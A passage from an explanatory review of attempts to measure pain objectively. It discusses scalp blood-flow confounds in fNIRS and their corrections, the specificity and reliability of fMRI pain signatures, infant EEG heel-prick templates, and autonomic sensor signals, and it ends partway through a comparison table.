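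The 2015 shock study tested whether the same thing happens in people. Its volunteers, all men, each received 12 mild and 12 strong shocks to the left thumb in random order. Each shock lasted five seconds and was followed by 25 seconds of rest. The researchers called the mild shocks innocuous but set them at a "pain level of 3" out of 10, so some may have hurt slightly. They placed ordinary detectors about 3 centimetres from the light sources and extra detectors only 8 millimetres away to form short-separation channels, in which the light samples mostly scalp.

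After the strong shocks, the signal in the short channels fell, consistent with less blood in the skin. After the team removed this skin signal from the ordinary channels, a localised brain response appeared over the area that processes touch. Four to six seconds after the shock began, oxyhaemoglobin there was significantly higher for strong shocks than for mild ones (p = 0.008).

The results over the front of the brain were weaker. Oxyhaemoglobin tended to fall after both kinds of shock, and the two did not differ significantly at four to six seconds (p = 0.38). The difference at 10 to 14 seconds was borderline (p = 0.05), and such results can easily arise by chance when researchers compare several time windows in 11 people. This is weak evidence that classifiers relying on frontal channels can detect the brain's response to pain.

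Some researchers think the skin contributes less than these studies suggest. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Quantitative Analysis* (Keshmiri, Sumioka and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 study by Sato and others, which found that forehead signals followed fMRI measurements of grey matter more closely than they followed skin blood flow. Keshmiri and colleagues' own results fall between these two views. They recorded forehead fNIRS and skin blood flow while older adults held a conversation and younger adults retold a story, among other tasks. Using transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal's past helps predict another's next value, they found that skin blood flow had a significant influence on the fNIRS signal in both of these tasks.

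They object to careless correction. No processing step can add information about the brain to a signal, and most steps lose some, so removing the skin's contribution may also remove some of the brain's. The warning is fair, but their test of how much brain information survived compares the cleaned signal with the original, which also contains the skin's contribution. The test therefore cannot confirm that what survived came from the brain.

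### Corrections and where they fail

The simplest correction is a filter, which removes changes that are faster or slower than the expected brain response. Filters work well on the heartbeat (about one cycle per second) and breathing (about one cycle every four seconds), but poorly on natural blood pressure waves that last about 7 to 20 seconds, because brain responses happen at a similar speed. They cannot remove the skin's response to the stimulus. In Kirilina and colleagues' task, a new block began every 65 seconds, so the brain and skin signals both repeated at that interval, and any filter that kept one would keep the other.

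Principal component analysis (PCA) finds patterns that many channels share. Researchers assume that skin blood flow affects the whole scalp while brain activity stays local, so they delete the one, two or three strongest shared patterns. In Keshmiri and colleagues' study, deleting two worked best and reduced the transfer entropy from skin to fNIRS signal from 0.58 to 0.08 in the story task. But either part of the assumption can be wrong. The painful shocks in the 2015 study changed the signal over both sides of the brain, and PCA can delete such a widespread response. In Kirilina and colleagues' study, forehead veins produced local skin signals whose location varied between people, and PCA could leave these in the data. Fernandez Rojas and colleagues used a filter and PCA in their 2019 classifier study but still list the lack of control for skin blood flow as a limitation.

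Short-separation regression uses a direct measurement of the scalp. The fNIRS community's consensus glossary, *The fNIRS glossary project*, defines a short-separation channel in adults as one with typically about 1 centimetre or less between source and detector. The basic correction subtracts a multiple of this channel from the long one:

corrected(t) = long(t) − α × short(t)

Here t is time, and α is the multiple of the short signal that best fits the long signal. With each signal measured relative to its own average, α = Σ(long × short) / Σ(short²), summed over all time points.

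This works perfectly if the long signal is the brain signal plus a multiple of the scalp signal, the short signal contains only the scalp signal, and the brain and scalp signals are uncorrelated. During a task they are correlated because the same event drives both. If their correlation is r, α also reflects part of the brain signal, and the subtraction removes a share r² of the brain signal's variance. In Kirilina and colleagues' study, the expected time courses of the scalp and brain responses had a correlation of 0.39, so the subtraction would remove about 15% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, it would remove 64%.

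Researchers can reduce this loss by estimating the brain response and the scalp contribution together:

long(t) = β × h(t) + α × short(t) + error(t)

In this equation, h(t) is the expected shape of the brain's response to the stimulus and β is its size. The 2015 shock study used a more flexible version that also estimated the shape. Both versions require the start time of each stimulus, which is easy to get in a laboratory. A bedside classifier is meant to detect whether something painful is happening, so it doesn't have those times and must use the simple subtraction, despite the loss.

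The short channel's position and spacing also matter. A review of fNIRS in exercise research, *Applications of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy (fNIRS) Neuroimaging in Exercise–Cognition Science*, recommends placing it within 1.5 centimetres of the long channel. Even then, a vein may run under one channel and miss the other. Spacing is a more serious problem in infants because their scalps and skulls are thin. *Ecological functional near-infrared spectroscopy in mobile children* cites an ideal short-channel spacing of 0.84 centimetres for adults and 0.215 centimetres for infants. A short channel built for adults would probably pick up brain signal in a newborn, and the subtraction would remove some of the response the classifier needs.

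Short channels also miss changes in the brain's own vessels that are unrelated to local activity. People in pain may breathe faster, which lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood and narrows vessels throughout the brain. The 2015 researchers did not measure carbon dioxide, but they argue that a drop would have caused a widespread change, whereas the response they found was local. This is reasonable for their result over the touch area, but a classifier that takes in every channel could still use a widespread change.

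Lemaire and colleagues compared ten ways of using short channels. They showed and played everyday scenes and sounds to 16 young adults and counted how many of 15 channels detected activity where they expected it, over the areas for vision and hearing. For oxyhaemoglobin, the results were:

| Correction | Channels with the expected activity |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 |
| Three short channels, combined with PCA | 10 of 15 |
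| Eight short channels, combined with PCA | 12 of 15 |

They recommend including every available short channel in the analysis instead of only the nearest or best-matching one. Any good correction makes a striking difference compared with none, but the test has limits for pain research. Methods score higher when they find the activity the researchers expected, and the stimuli were harmless and probably much less arousing than a shock. None of the channels were on the forehead.

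There is also little agreement on method. Lemaire and colleagues describe a project in which 38 teams analysed the same two fNIRS datasets. Most used an equation like the one above, but 46% of those teams entered a single short channel, 39% entered several signals or their principal components and 6% entered only the first principal component. None reported how many short channels they used or where these were. *Best practices for fNIRS publications* (Yücel, Lühmann and colleagues, 2021), written by 22 authors from many of the field's leading laboratories, had already provided guidance by then. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a pain study "corrected for skin blood flow" unless the study also reports the method and the position of the short channels.

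Another option is to record blood pressure or skin blood flow with separate instruments and remove the parts of the optical signal that vary with them, but the result depends on where the instruments are placed. In *Denoising of neuronal signal from mixed systemic low-frequency oscillation*, recordings from the ear correlated highly with oxyhaemoglobin on the forehead, but ear and finger signals differed during the same task. Takahashi, Takikawa and Kawagoe (2016), in *Differences in the Pulsatile Component of the Skin Hemodynamic Response*, found that the strength of the pulse in the skin rose on the forehead and fell at the fingertip while people listed words, so using a finger sensor to correct a forehead signal would have given misleading results.

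Measuring blood flow in the forehead skin does not fully solve the problem. The laser Doppler probe in Kirilina and colleagues' study reached less than a millimetre into the skin, much shallower than the veins that produced most of the unwanted signal. Its measure of blood content did not change significantly during the task, even though the fNIRS signal did. A systematic review, *The Influence of Extracerebral Tissue on Continuous Wave Near-Infrared Spectroscopy in Adults*, advises researchers who study this problem to use at least one reference measurement for each layer of tissue. Correcting for any measure of arousal that rises with pain can also remove part of the brain's response, as correcting with the short channel can.

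Some teams change how they measure the light. Kirilina and colleagues' device timed how long light took to return, so researchers could give more weight to light that went deeper. This cut the scalp signal by roughly half or more in most channels, but the signal remained significant in three of the four. *Exclusive detection of cerebral hemodynamics in functional near-infrared spectroscopy* proposes switching the reflectance of the scalp surface, for example with a mirror. In simulations, a reflective surface lengthened the light's path in the scalp and shortened it in the deeper layers. Because readings at the two reflectances weight the layers differently, software could in principle use them to solve the layered equation for the brain.

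Measuring deoxyhaemoglobin is a simpler way to limit interference from skin blood flow. Kirilina and colleagues found no significant scalp signal in it, and in Lemaire and colleagues' test it showed the expected activity in 9 of 15 channels without correction. Many researchers prefer oxyhaemoglobin, partly because its signal is larger. Deoxyhaemoglobin may also be less reliable with painful stimuli. When He and colleagues pinched the rats with intact scalps, deoxyhaemoglobin fell across almost the whole image.

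### Could the skin signal be useful anyway?

A developer might reply that the source of the signal does not matter, since nurses judge pain from grimaces, which are not brain activity either. If blood flow in the forehead reliably changes when people are in pain, removing its contribution may make a classifier less accurate.

This argument is good as long as conditions at the bedside match those in the laboratory. But the skin responds to much more than pain. Kirilina and colleagues' volunteers produced a skin signal when they sorted words, and He and colleagues' rats produced one when someone brushed a paw. A classifier that relies on skin blood flow detects arousal, and may raise false alarms when a patient is frightened or trying to follow a conversation. A skin-conductance sensor can also detect arousal, with much simpler equipment.

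A classifier that detects arousal should also fail when something other than pain controls the skin vessels. Drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing vessels are common in intensive care, and vessels that are already narrow have less room to respond, which could make the classifier miss pain. Kirilina and colleagues point out that autonomic control changes with age and may change with some illnesses, and that their results apply only to healthy adults. Newborns, older people with dementia and patients in intensive care differ from those volunteers in age, health or both. This failure is predicted from physiology, and testing the prediction would require recordings from such patients.

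Developers can test whether a classifier depends on skin blood flow. They could train a second classifier on the short channels alone, using the same people and labels. If it scores as well as the original, the original's accuracy is not evidence that it detects brain activity. They could also test the original on painless events that cause arousal, such as a sudden loud noise or a difficult sum, and count how often it labels them as pain. A drop in accuracy after short-separation regression is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have relied on skin blood flow, or the correction may have removed part of a real brain response to pain.

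## Whether fMRI and EEG patterns are specific to pain

fMRI mostly avoids interference from blood flow in the skin because it images the scalp and brain separately. It also images regions too deep for fNIRS light to reach, including the insula (a fold of cortex inside the side of the brain) and the thalamus, which relays signals from the body. But the brain signals it detects can still have little to do with pain.

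### How a brain scan becomes a score

The scanner divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels. Researchers measure how much the signal in each voxel changes during a stimulus, and a machine-learning algorithm gives each voxel a weight. The weight is positive if more activity there goes with more pain and negative if it goes with less. To score a new scan, software multiplies each voxel's change (x) by its weight (w) and adds everything up, along with a constant c:

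score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

For example, a classifier might use three voxels, with weights of +2, +1 and −1, and c = 0. A scan with changes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.0. A scan with changes of 0.1, 0.8 and 0 also scores 1.0, although its largest change is in the second voxel instead of the first. A painless event can therefore get a high score if it activates enough of the positively weighted voxels.

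In *Towards a Physiology-Based Measure of Pain*, Brown, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) trained an fMRI classifier on eight healthy volunteers and tested it on others. Each person felt 14 painful and 14 painless 30-second heat stimuli on the forearm. The painless stimuli were at 38 °C, and the painful ones were at the temperature that person had rated 7 out of 10, about 46 °C on average. The classifier used 65,839 voxels and compared brain activity during each stimulus with activity in the 20 seconds before it.

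The classifier labeled 86.6% of the stimuli correctly in eight new people and 74.6% in another eight, or 81% overall, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 61% to 100%. The best classifier restricted to one small region used the secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and pain, and reached 72%.

The painful stimulus was also the hotter one, so the classifier may have learned to detect any strong stimulus. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet tested whether it could distinguish pain from expecting pain, imagining it, seeing someone else in pain or being socially excluded. They also noted that the method needs a pain-free period for comparison, which is hard to find when a patient is in constant pain.

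### The Neurologic Pain Signature

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) ran some of those missing tests in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*. They trained a set of weights, the Neurologic Pain Signature, to predict the pain ratings of 20 healthy people who each received 12 heat stimuli at each of four strengths, from painless warmth to strong pain. A higher score should therefore mean more pain. For people left out of the training, its predictions were off by about one point on a nine-point scale.

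The team then applied the same weights to new volunteers. In one study, the volunteers had recently gone through an unwanted romantic breakup. During the scan, they felt painful heat and mild warmth, and looked at photographs of their ex-partner and a close friend.

| People | Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct when comparing two scans of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (training study, cross-validated) | Painful heat and warmth | 95% | 95% | 100% |
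| 33 | Painful and painless heat | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| 40 | Painful heat and warmth | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| 40 | Painful heat and photo of ex-partner | 85% | 73% | 95% |

The last column has the most impressive results but is the least relevant to a non-verbal patient. It reports a test in which the software receives two scans of the same person and picks the one taken during greater pain. Sensitivity and specificity come from a harder test, which compares a single score with a fixed cut-off. Wager and colleagues write that this kind of test would be useful in more clinical situations but is less accurate.

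The results for the 40 people are also the fairest, because the team used the cut-off from the training study. For the 33 people, who were scanned in a stronger scanner, the team chose a new cut-off that gave the fewest errors on the same scans used to test it.

In a fourth study, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller. The signature's response fell by 53% at the highest drug concentration, whether or not people knew they were receiving the drug. This is good evidence that the signature responds to changes in pain processing and not just to skin temperature. But the researchers stated that it could not yet be used in clinical tests.

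### Responses to any striking event

Painful stimuli reliably activate the thalamus, insula, secondary somatosensory cortex and anterior cingulate cortex (a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes). Many researchers came to call this set the "pain matrix", but other stimuli activate it too. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* reports that Mouraux and colleagues compared painful and painless stimuli in 2011 and found that activity in these regions largely varied with how much a stimulus stood out, whichever sense it reached.

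Recordings from single brain cells also suggest that few cells respond only to painful stimuli. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (Mouraux and Iannetti, 2018) describes a study in awake monkeys of 244 cells that responded to touch or heat on the body. Of these, 21 responded to harmful heat, but only one responded solely to harmful heat and pressure. About a third of the 21 also fired when a new or threatening object approached the skin.

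In *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) scanned two people born unable to feel pain and four people of similar age who could. The two pain-free people have a mutation that disables a sodium channel that nerves in the body need to signal harm, but they can still feel touch. The researchers poked each person on the back of the hand with a sharp point 24 times, for one second each time.

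The two pain-free people and the four others rated the pokes about equally intense (4.6 and 4.4 out of 10), but only the others felt pain, which they rated 3.2 out of 10. The "pain matrix" was active in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A study of six people could easily have missed a difference in the strength of this activity, but two people are enough to show that the activity can occur without pain.

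In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, Tor Wager argued that Salomons and colleagues should have measured how much activity increased with a stronger stimulus in people who felt pain, and compared that with the increase in the pair who felt none. He also holds that a pattern within these regions can be specific to pain even if the regions themselves are not. Salomons and colleagues compared activity levels by region and did not apply the signature's weights, so their result is stronger evidence against the "pain matrix" than against the signature.

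A later case supports Wager's distinction. *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers made the skin more sensitive with capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot. The signature responded in healthy people but not in a person with a mutation in the same sodium channel. But this mutation blocks the nerve signals that normally lead to pain, so a measure of nociception would also have shown no response.

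### Which painless states the signature has passed

Wager's group and others have tested the signature against many painless states. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that it distinguished pain from warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain and pictures linked to rejection in 90 to 100% of the people tested. This figure comes from comparing scans of the same person, not from applying a fixed cut-off.

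The test with the ex-partner photographs also supports the idea that patterns matter more than regions. The photographs activated several of the same regions as painful heat, but the signature's weights within any one of these regions were still enough to identify which scan involved heat, with an average accuracy of 78%.

Unpleasant pictures produce a different pattern from pain. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (*A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, 2015) trained a signature on 121 people's emotional reactions to upsetting images and tested it on 61 others. It did not respond to painful heat, and it separated emotion from pain with 92% accuracy. Han and colleagues note that the pain signature does not respond to upsetting images.

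Mouraux and Iannetti reply that all of these comparisons are too easy. Mild warmth is less striking than burning heat, and a photograph does not touch the body, so the signature could be detecting any striking event on the skin, painful or not. They argue that a proper control must be as unpleasant as the pain, attract as much attention and matter as much to the person. They also point out that proving a response never occurs without pain would require testing every painless state, which nobody can do. Researchers can only make the claim more probable by testing more of these states.

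Across eight studies, Han and colleagues found that the signature responds strongly to painful heat, with an average effect size (the average response divided by its spread across people) of 1.92. But this does not rule out a response to other states. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* (Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, 2021), which Wager co-wrote, tested the signature against breathlessness and finger opposition (touching the fingers to the thumb). These are harder controls than a photograph because both involve sensations in the body. Han and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the signature may respond to some degree to painless movement. They also report that activity in only one of the signature's regions, the back of the insula, distinguished pain from both breathlessness and finger movement, so that region may be a better starting point for a future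 signature.

The signature can also miss changes in pain. In one experiment that Mouraux and Iannetti cite, volunteers made a stimulus hurt more or less by imagining that it did, but the signature did not change to match. Placebos reduce pain ratings moderately (an effect size of 0.66) but barely change the signature (0.07), according to a meta-analysis that Han and colleagues cite. Han and colleagues see this as an advantage for drug trials, since the signature could show whether a drug does more than raise expectations. That works if placebos mostly change how people report pain, but if placebos make people hurt less, the signature misses part of the pain and measures something closer to nociception.

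### From a positive scan to the probability of pain

Reverse inference means concluding from a brain pattern that someone is in a certain mental state. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* notes that researchers have used it to argue that patients in a minimally conscious state can feel pain. A 2015 Oxford press release also used it, announcing that newborns feel pain as adults do on the grounds that similar brain regions respond.

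Experiments usually measure how often the pattern appears when people are in pain. A clinician needs the opposite, the probability of pain given the pattern. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(pain | pattern) = P(pattern | pain) × P(pain) / [P(pattern | pain) × P(pain) + P(pattern | no pain) × P(no pain)]

P(pain) is the probability of pain before the scan. P(pattern | pain) is the sensitivity, and P(pattern | no pain) is the false-alarm rate, or one minus the specificity.

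In tests with painful heat and photographs of ex-partners, the signature had a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. If those rates held for 100 patients, 20 of them in pain, the scan would be positive for 17 of the 20 and for about 22 of the other 80. Of the 39 positive scans, 17 (44%) would come from patients in pain. A positive scan would therefore raise the probability of pain from 20% to 44%, which is useful but still leaves pain less likely than not.

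The next table holds sensitivity at 85% and varies only how often painless states produce the pattern. The first two rates come from the 2013 studies, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Painless cases with a positive scan | Probability of pain after a positive scan, if it was 20% before | If it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (painless heat) | 75% | 92% |
| 27% (photo of ex-partner) | 44% | 76% |
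| 60% | 26% | 59% |
| 85% | 20% | 50% |

In the last row, painless states produce the pattern as often as pain does, so a positive scan doesn't change the probability that a patient is in pain, even though the scan detects 85% of pain. A negative scan doesn't rule out pain either. With the 27% false-alarm rate and a 50% probability of pain before the scan, about 17% of patients with a negative scan would be in pain.

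A pain marker's false-alarm rate depends on what else patients are experiencing. Mouraux and Iannetti concede that a marker can be useful without being specific to pain, provided that nothing else changes it in the setting where clinicians use it. That may be true in a quiet laboratory, but patients in intensive care struggle for breath, move and hear alarms, and no one has measured how often the signature gives a false alarm there.

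Inferring pain from activity in a single brain region is even weaker. In a database of brain-imaging studies, a study that reported activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex had a 12% probability of being about pain. The probability was the same for emotion and for memory, and 19% for attention. These percentages partly reflect which topics researchers choose to study, so they do not apply directly to a patient, but they show that activity in this region is weak evidence of pain by itself.

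### Repeating the test on the same person

Han and colleagues, including Wager, used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure how stable the signature's scores are. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. It is 1 if repeated tests rank everyone identically and near 0 if the differences are mostly noise.

| Time between tests | People | Trials per person | ICC of the signature | ICC of pain ratings |
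|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day (eight studies) | 295 | 69.5 on average | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| About 5 days | 29 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| About 1 month | 40 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The low reliability at one month is probably due largely to the small number of trials. In the same-day studies, the ICC was similarly low when the team used only five trials per person. Excellent reliability required at least 60 trials on average, whereas a single pain rating was enough to achieve it. Even at 30 seconds each, 60 painful stimuli would take half an hour.

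The ICC also determines how precise one person's score is, because the standard error of a score is the group's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − ICC). An ICC of 0.84 gives a standard error of 0.4 standard deviations, so a person whose true score is average could easily score anywhere from about the 22nd to the 78th percentile. With an ICC of 0.46, the range is about the 7th to the 93rd.

Some of the reliability may not come from pain. The team usually compared heat with rest, which gave an average ICC of 0.81, but the average fell to 0.25 when they compared hotter stimuli with the mildest ones. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another adds noise, which explains part of the drop. The team also suggests that comparisons with rest are more reliable because they include the brain's general response to a striking stimulus. Critics believe the signature mainly measures that response.

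Even if the signature were highly reliable, it would not be a good way to compare people. It tracked trial-to-trial changes in pain well within one person (an effect size of 1.45). Between people, its correlation with pain ratings was only 0.20, so it explained about 4% of the variation in those ratings. Han and colleagues conclude that it cannot replace pain ratings as a measure of individual differences. They suggest that some people may rate their pain more stoically, and that head movement, breathing and heart rate may affect the scans.

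Averaging reduces noise but can make a method look more useful than it is. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* combined the signature with a second one, SIIPS1, which captures influences on pain such as expectation and a sense of control. Together they explained 25.7% of the variation in ratings of single stimuli and 89.4% after averaging over 25 stimuli. The researchers had grouped stimuli with similar ratings, which is impossible for a patient who gives no ratings. They argue that other groupings would work too, such as stimuli given before and after a drug. This is reasonable for a drug trial, where researchers can also average over many people, but a nurse who wants to know whether one patient is in pain now has much less data to average.

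### Other scanners and other kinds of pain

The signature's weights come from brain scans taken during heat on the left forearm, and later studies have tested them on other kinds of pain. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied them to scans of 165 healthy people during pain in the skin or the internal organs, and found a match in every study. The average correlation was small (0.074) but consistent, and about four times as strong as the match with a signature of social rejection.

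*Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* (2025) found that heat and pressure produced partly different brain responses even though they were about equally painful on average. Both activated the front of the insula, but heat activated the back of the insula more, and pressure activated the primary somatosensory cortex more. In several regions, activity kept rising throughout the heat but peaked early during pressure. A classifier trained on heat pain may therefore underestimate another type of pain of equal strength, or miss it if researchers analyze the wrong moment.

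Lasting pain may differ even more. Mouraux and Iannetti describe a study of people with chronic back pain in which a painful stimulus produced the usual pattern, but natural changes in their back pain were linked to activity in quite different regions. People with brain damage can also feel pain without the expected pattern. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had little left of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex or amygdala but still felt pain, sometimes excessively. Wager and colleagues themselves warned that a signature could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain.

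Brain signatures of pain and facial expressions may also carry different information. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that existing brain signatures could not predict how strongly healthy volunteers grimaced at painful heat. Observer scales rely heavily on grimaces, so if a scan and a nurse's rating disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

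*From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a 2026 review, repeats the criticism that these regions respond to painless events and that their activity does not always rise with the pain people report.

### The newborn brain's response to a heel prick

Researchers can study responses to painful stimuli in newborns because hospitals routinely prick their heels to take blood. In 2010, Slater and colleagues found a change in voltage at the top of the head about half a second after the prick. Hartley and colleagues later turned it into a template, a standard waveform that researchers compare with each new EEG recording. *Nociception and the neonatal brain* reports that the response grows with the force of the stimulus and does not appear after sounds, flashes of light or a light touch. Researchers then checked the template in four independent studies.

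*Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation* describes how researchers decide whether a single baby has responded to a harmful stimulus. They take the signal from one electrode between 400 and 700 milliseconds after the prick, shift it by up to 50 milliseconds to align it with the template, and calculate how strongly the template is present. They score background recordings, in which someone held the foot without pricking it, in the same way. They count the baby as responding if the prick scores above a cut-off at 80% of the range of the background scores. If that means the 80th percentile, about one in five background recordings would also pass.

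The painless controls are a strength because a light touch also produces a wave at about 250 milliseconds, so a program that used the whole recording could misclassify touch as pain. The template avoids this by using only the later part of the recording. In *The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour*, the later response in six infants was significantly stronger after the heel prick than after a harmless stimulus, and it increased with the force of milder sharp stimuli.

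But a light touch is also less striking than a prick, so the objection to the adult signature applies here too. In adults, Mouraux and Iannetti report that the large EEG wave after a brief painful stimulus looks much the same after an equally striking touch. Repeating a painful stimulus three times, one second apart, shrinks the wave without reducing the pain, and pain that builds slowly produces a much smaller wave than sudden pain. They mention one better candidate in adults, fast "gamma" rhythms that electrodes inside the brain recorded in the insula after painful heat but not after equally striking sounds, lights or touches.

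The infant template has a similar restriction. It works only when the exact time of the stimulus is known, so it suits a blood test but cannot monitor a baby for hours after surgery.

Studies of sucrose show how hard it is to tell whether the template measures pain or nociception. Nurses often give newborns a little sucrose before a painful procedure, and a review of 74 studies with over 7,000 infants suggests that it works. But *Improving the treatment of infant pain* describes a blinded randomised trial in which sucrose changed neither the brain's response to the heel prick nor the reflex that pulls the leg away. Sucrose may calm babies' faces while they still feel pain. Or it may relieve pain, and the template may measure nociception, which sucrose leaves unchanged. Because newborns cannot report their pain, we cannot ask them which explanation is right.

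The template may still be useful in drug trials, where researchers compare groups. But differences between babies often make large samples necessary, according to *Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials*, a study of 92 newborns that reduces the problem by first measuring each baby's response to a mild stimulus. *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts some behavioural scales as outcomes for pain trials in newborns, but only because nothing better is available. That 2025 paper is the plan for a systematic review of whether the EEG response would be good enough to use as an outcome.

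### Applying the adult signature to newborns

In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) used weights derived from adults who could report their pain. They scanned 37 healthy newborns, in groups of 15 and 22, and ten adults while a researcher pressed a blunt-tipped probe or something similar against the foot. The forces used on the babies were 64 and 128 millinewtons, the second about the weight of 13 grams. Adults called the stimulus mildly painful, and it does not visibly upset babies.

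The Neurologic Pain Signature appeared in both groups of newborns at the stronger force (p = 0.048 and p = 0.001). Cosine similarity to the signature, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.008 to 0.018 in the babies and 0.012 to 0.024 in adults at the same forces. These values are tiny, partly because single scans are noisy, so the result is clearer for a group than for any one baby.

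The response was larger for the stronger force, but the difference was not significant in either group. It became significant when the team pooled the babies and looked only at regions with positive weights (p = 0.034). SIIPS1, the signature linked to expectation and control, appeared in adults but not in newborns. Regions that become less active in adults during pain became more active in the babies.

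Duff and colleagues conclude that newborns process the basic intensity of a harmful stimulus much as adults do, but without the influence of expectation and context. The first part of this conclusion fits the data, though it concerns nociception more directly than pain. They also argue that because the signature is specific to pain in adults, the babies' scans are less likely to reflect attention or stress. This argument is weaker because the newborns' brains responded differently from adults' in the regions that help separate pain from other states.

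The study did not include a painless stimulus for the babies. The team checked four control signatures, including those for upsetting pictures and social rejection, but only in the adults, and none appeared. They acknowledge that they need more control conditions to show specificity in infants, and state that fMRI is not a practical way to measure infants' pain in the clinic. A harmless tap on the same foot, sudden enough to startle the baby, would be a good first control.

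## Skin conductance, pulse and breathing as signs of pain

Skin conductance sensors and fingertip pulse sensors are cheap and can run all day at the bedside, so many pain classifiers use their signals instead of brain activity. The signals reflect activity in the autonomic nervous system, which also responds to fear, effort, fever and many drugs.

### From a harmful stimulus to the sensors

When signals from a harmful stimulus reach the spinal cord and brain, the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system becomes more active. The parasympathetic branch, which calms the body, becomes less active. Each sensor records one result:

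| Sensor | What the nerves do | Features | Usual change with pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes on the fingers | Sympathetic fibres release acetylcholine, which activates sweat glands | Slow level of skin conductance, size and number of quick rises | Increase |
| Light sensor on a finger | Sympathetic fibres release noradrenaline, which narrows vessels | Height of the pulse wave | Decrease |
| Electrodes on the chest or limbs | Sympathetic fibres speed up the heart, and the vagus nerve (parasympathetic) slows it less | Heart rate, variation in the time between beats | Faster, often with less variation |
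| Belt around the chest | The brainstem alters breathing | Rate, depth and regularity | Varies |

The signals change at different speeds. *Multimodal Detection of Pain and Anticipation Anxiety from Ultra-Short Duration Wearable Sensors* (Peitzsch, Geary and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quick rise in skin conductance can start up to five seconds after the stimulus and lasts one to three seconds on average. The heart's response to noradrenaline is slower, so the classifier in *A Multimodal Autonomic Sensing Framework for Objective Assessment of Patient Responses* (Kong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 10 seconds of skin conductance but 20 seconds of heartbeats.

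Breathing is the least predictable signal, because some people in pain pant and others hold their breath.

### Other causes of the same changes

Changes in skin conductance, pulse and breathing may have many causes, so inferring pain from them is the same reverse inference that weakens brain signatures. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* makes this inference, reasoning that since pain changes these signals, changes in them can indicate pain. It also calls them more reliable than facial expressions because people cannot fake them, but that does not rule out causes other than pain.

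Stress detectors use the same sensors, as *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* describes. *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026) notes that autonomic signals mainly reflect general arousal and are strongly influenced by activity, posture, emotion and surroundings. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) reports that positive feelings also produce bodily changes similar to those of acute stress.

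These causes can also add up. In *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals* (2026), a mental task and physical exertion each raised the slowly changing level of skin conductance, and neither changed the effect of the other. A frightened patient struggling against a nurse's grip could therefore produce a larger signal than fear or effort would alone.

Pain can raise heart rate by less than people's heart rates normally differ. In *Priming of the autonomic nervous system after an experimental human pain model*, average heart rate rose from 63.0 to 66.5 beats per minute during painful heat, while individuals varied around those averages by about 10 beats. If the rates follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person in pain would have a higher heart rate than a randomly chosen person without pain only about 59% of the time. Comparing each patient with their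 own resting rate helps, but fever also raises heart rate, typically by around 8 to 10 beats per minute for each degree Celsius.

Arousal can also outlast the pain. *Nocebo Effect on Pain‐Related Autonomic Responses in a State of Experimentally‐Induced Sensitization* reports that average resting skin conductance rose from 32.0 to 47.5 microsiemens (µS) during painful heat and was still 44.5 µS afterwards. It was also above its initial level when the volunteers later listened to sounds. A classifier that learned "no pain" from a baseline recorded before the first painful stimulus, as in AI4Pain, could mistake this lingering arousal for pain.

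### Comparing pain with fear, sadness and painless stimuli

In *Comparing multimodal physiological responses to social and physical pain in healthy participants*, Jang, Eum and colleagues (2024) tested whether the body reacts differently to pain and to sadness. Their 73 healthy volunteers watched a one-minute film clip of a son grieving for his father. They also had a blood-pressure cuff slowly inflated to a painful 250 mmHg. They rated the two experiences about equally intense, at 5.7 and 5.6 out of 7. The controls were a neutral clip from the same drama and an uninflated cuff.

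The table shows average skin conductance. The last two columns estimate how well skin conductance would distinguish the painful cuff from each alternative, assuming the readings follow bell curves.

| Measure | Uninflated cuff | Painful cuff | Sad film | AUC, painful and uninflated cuff | AUC, painful cuff and sad film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow level | 0.23 µS | 0.32 µS | 0.30 µS | 0.80 | 0.57 |
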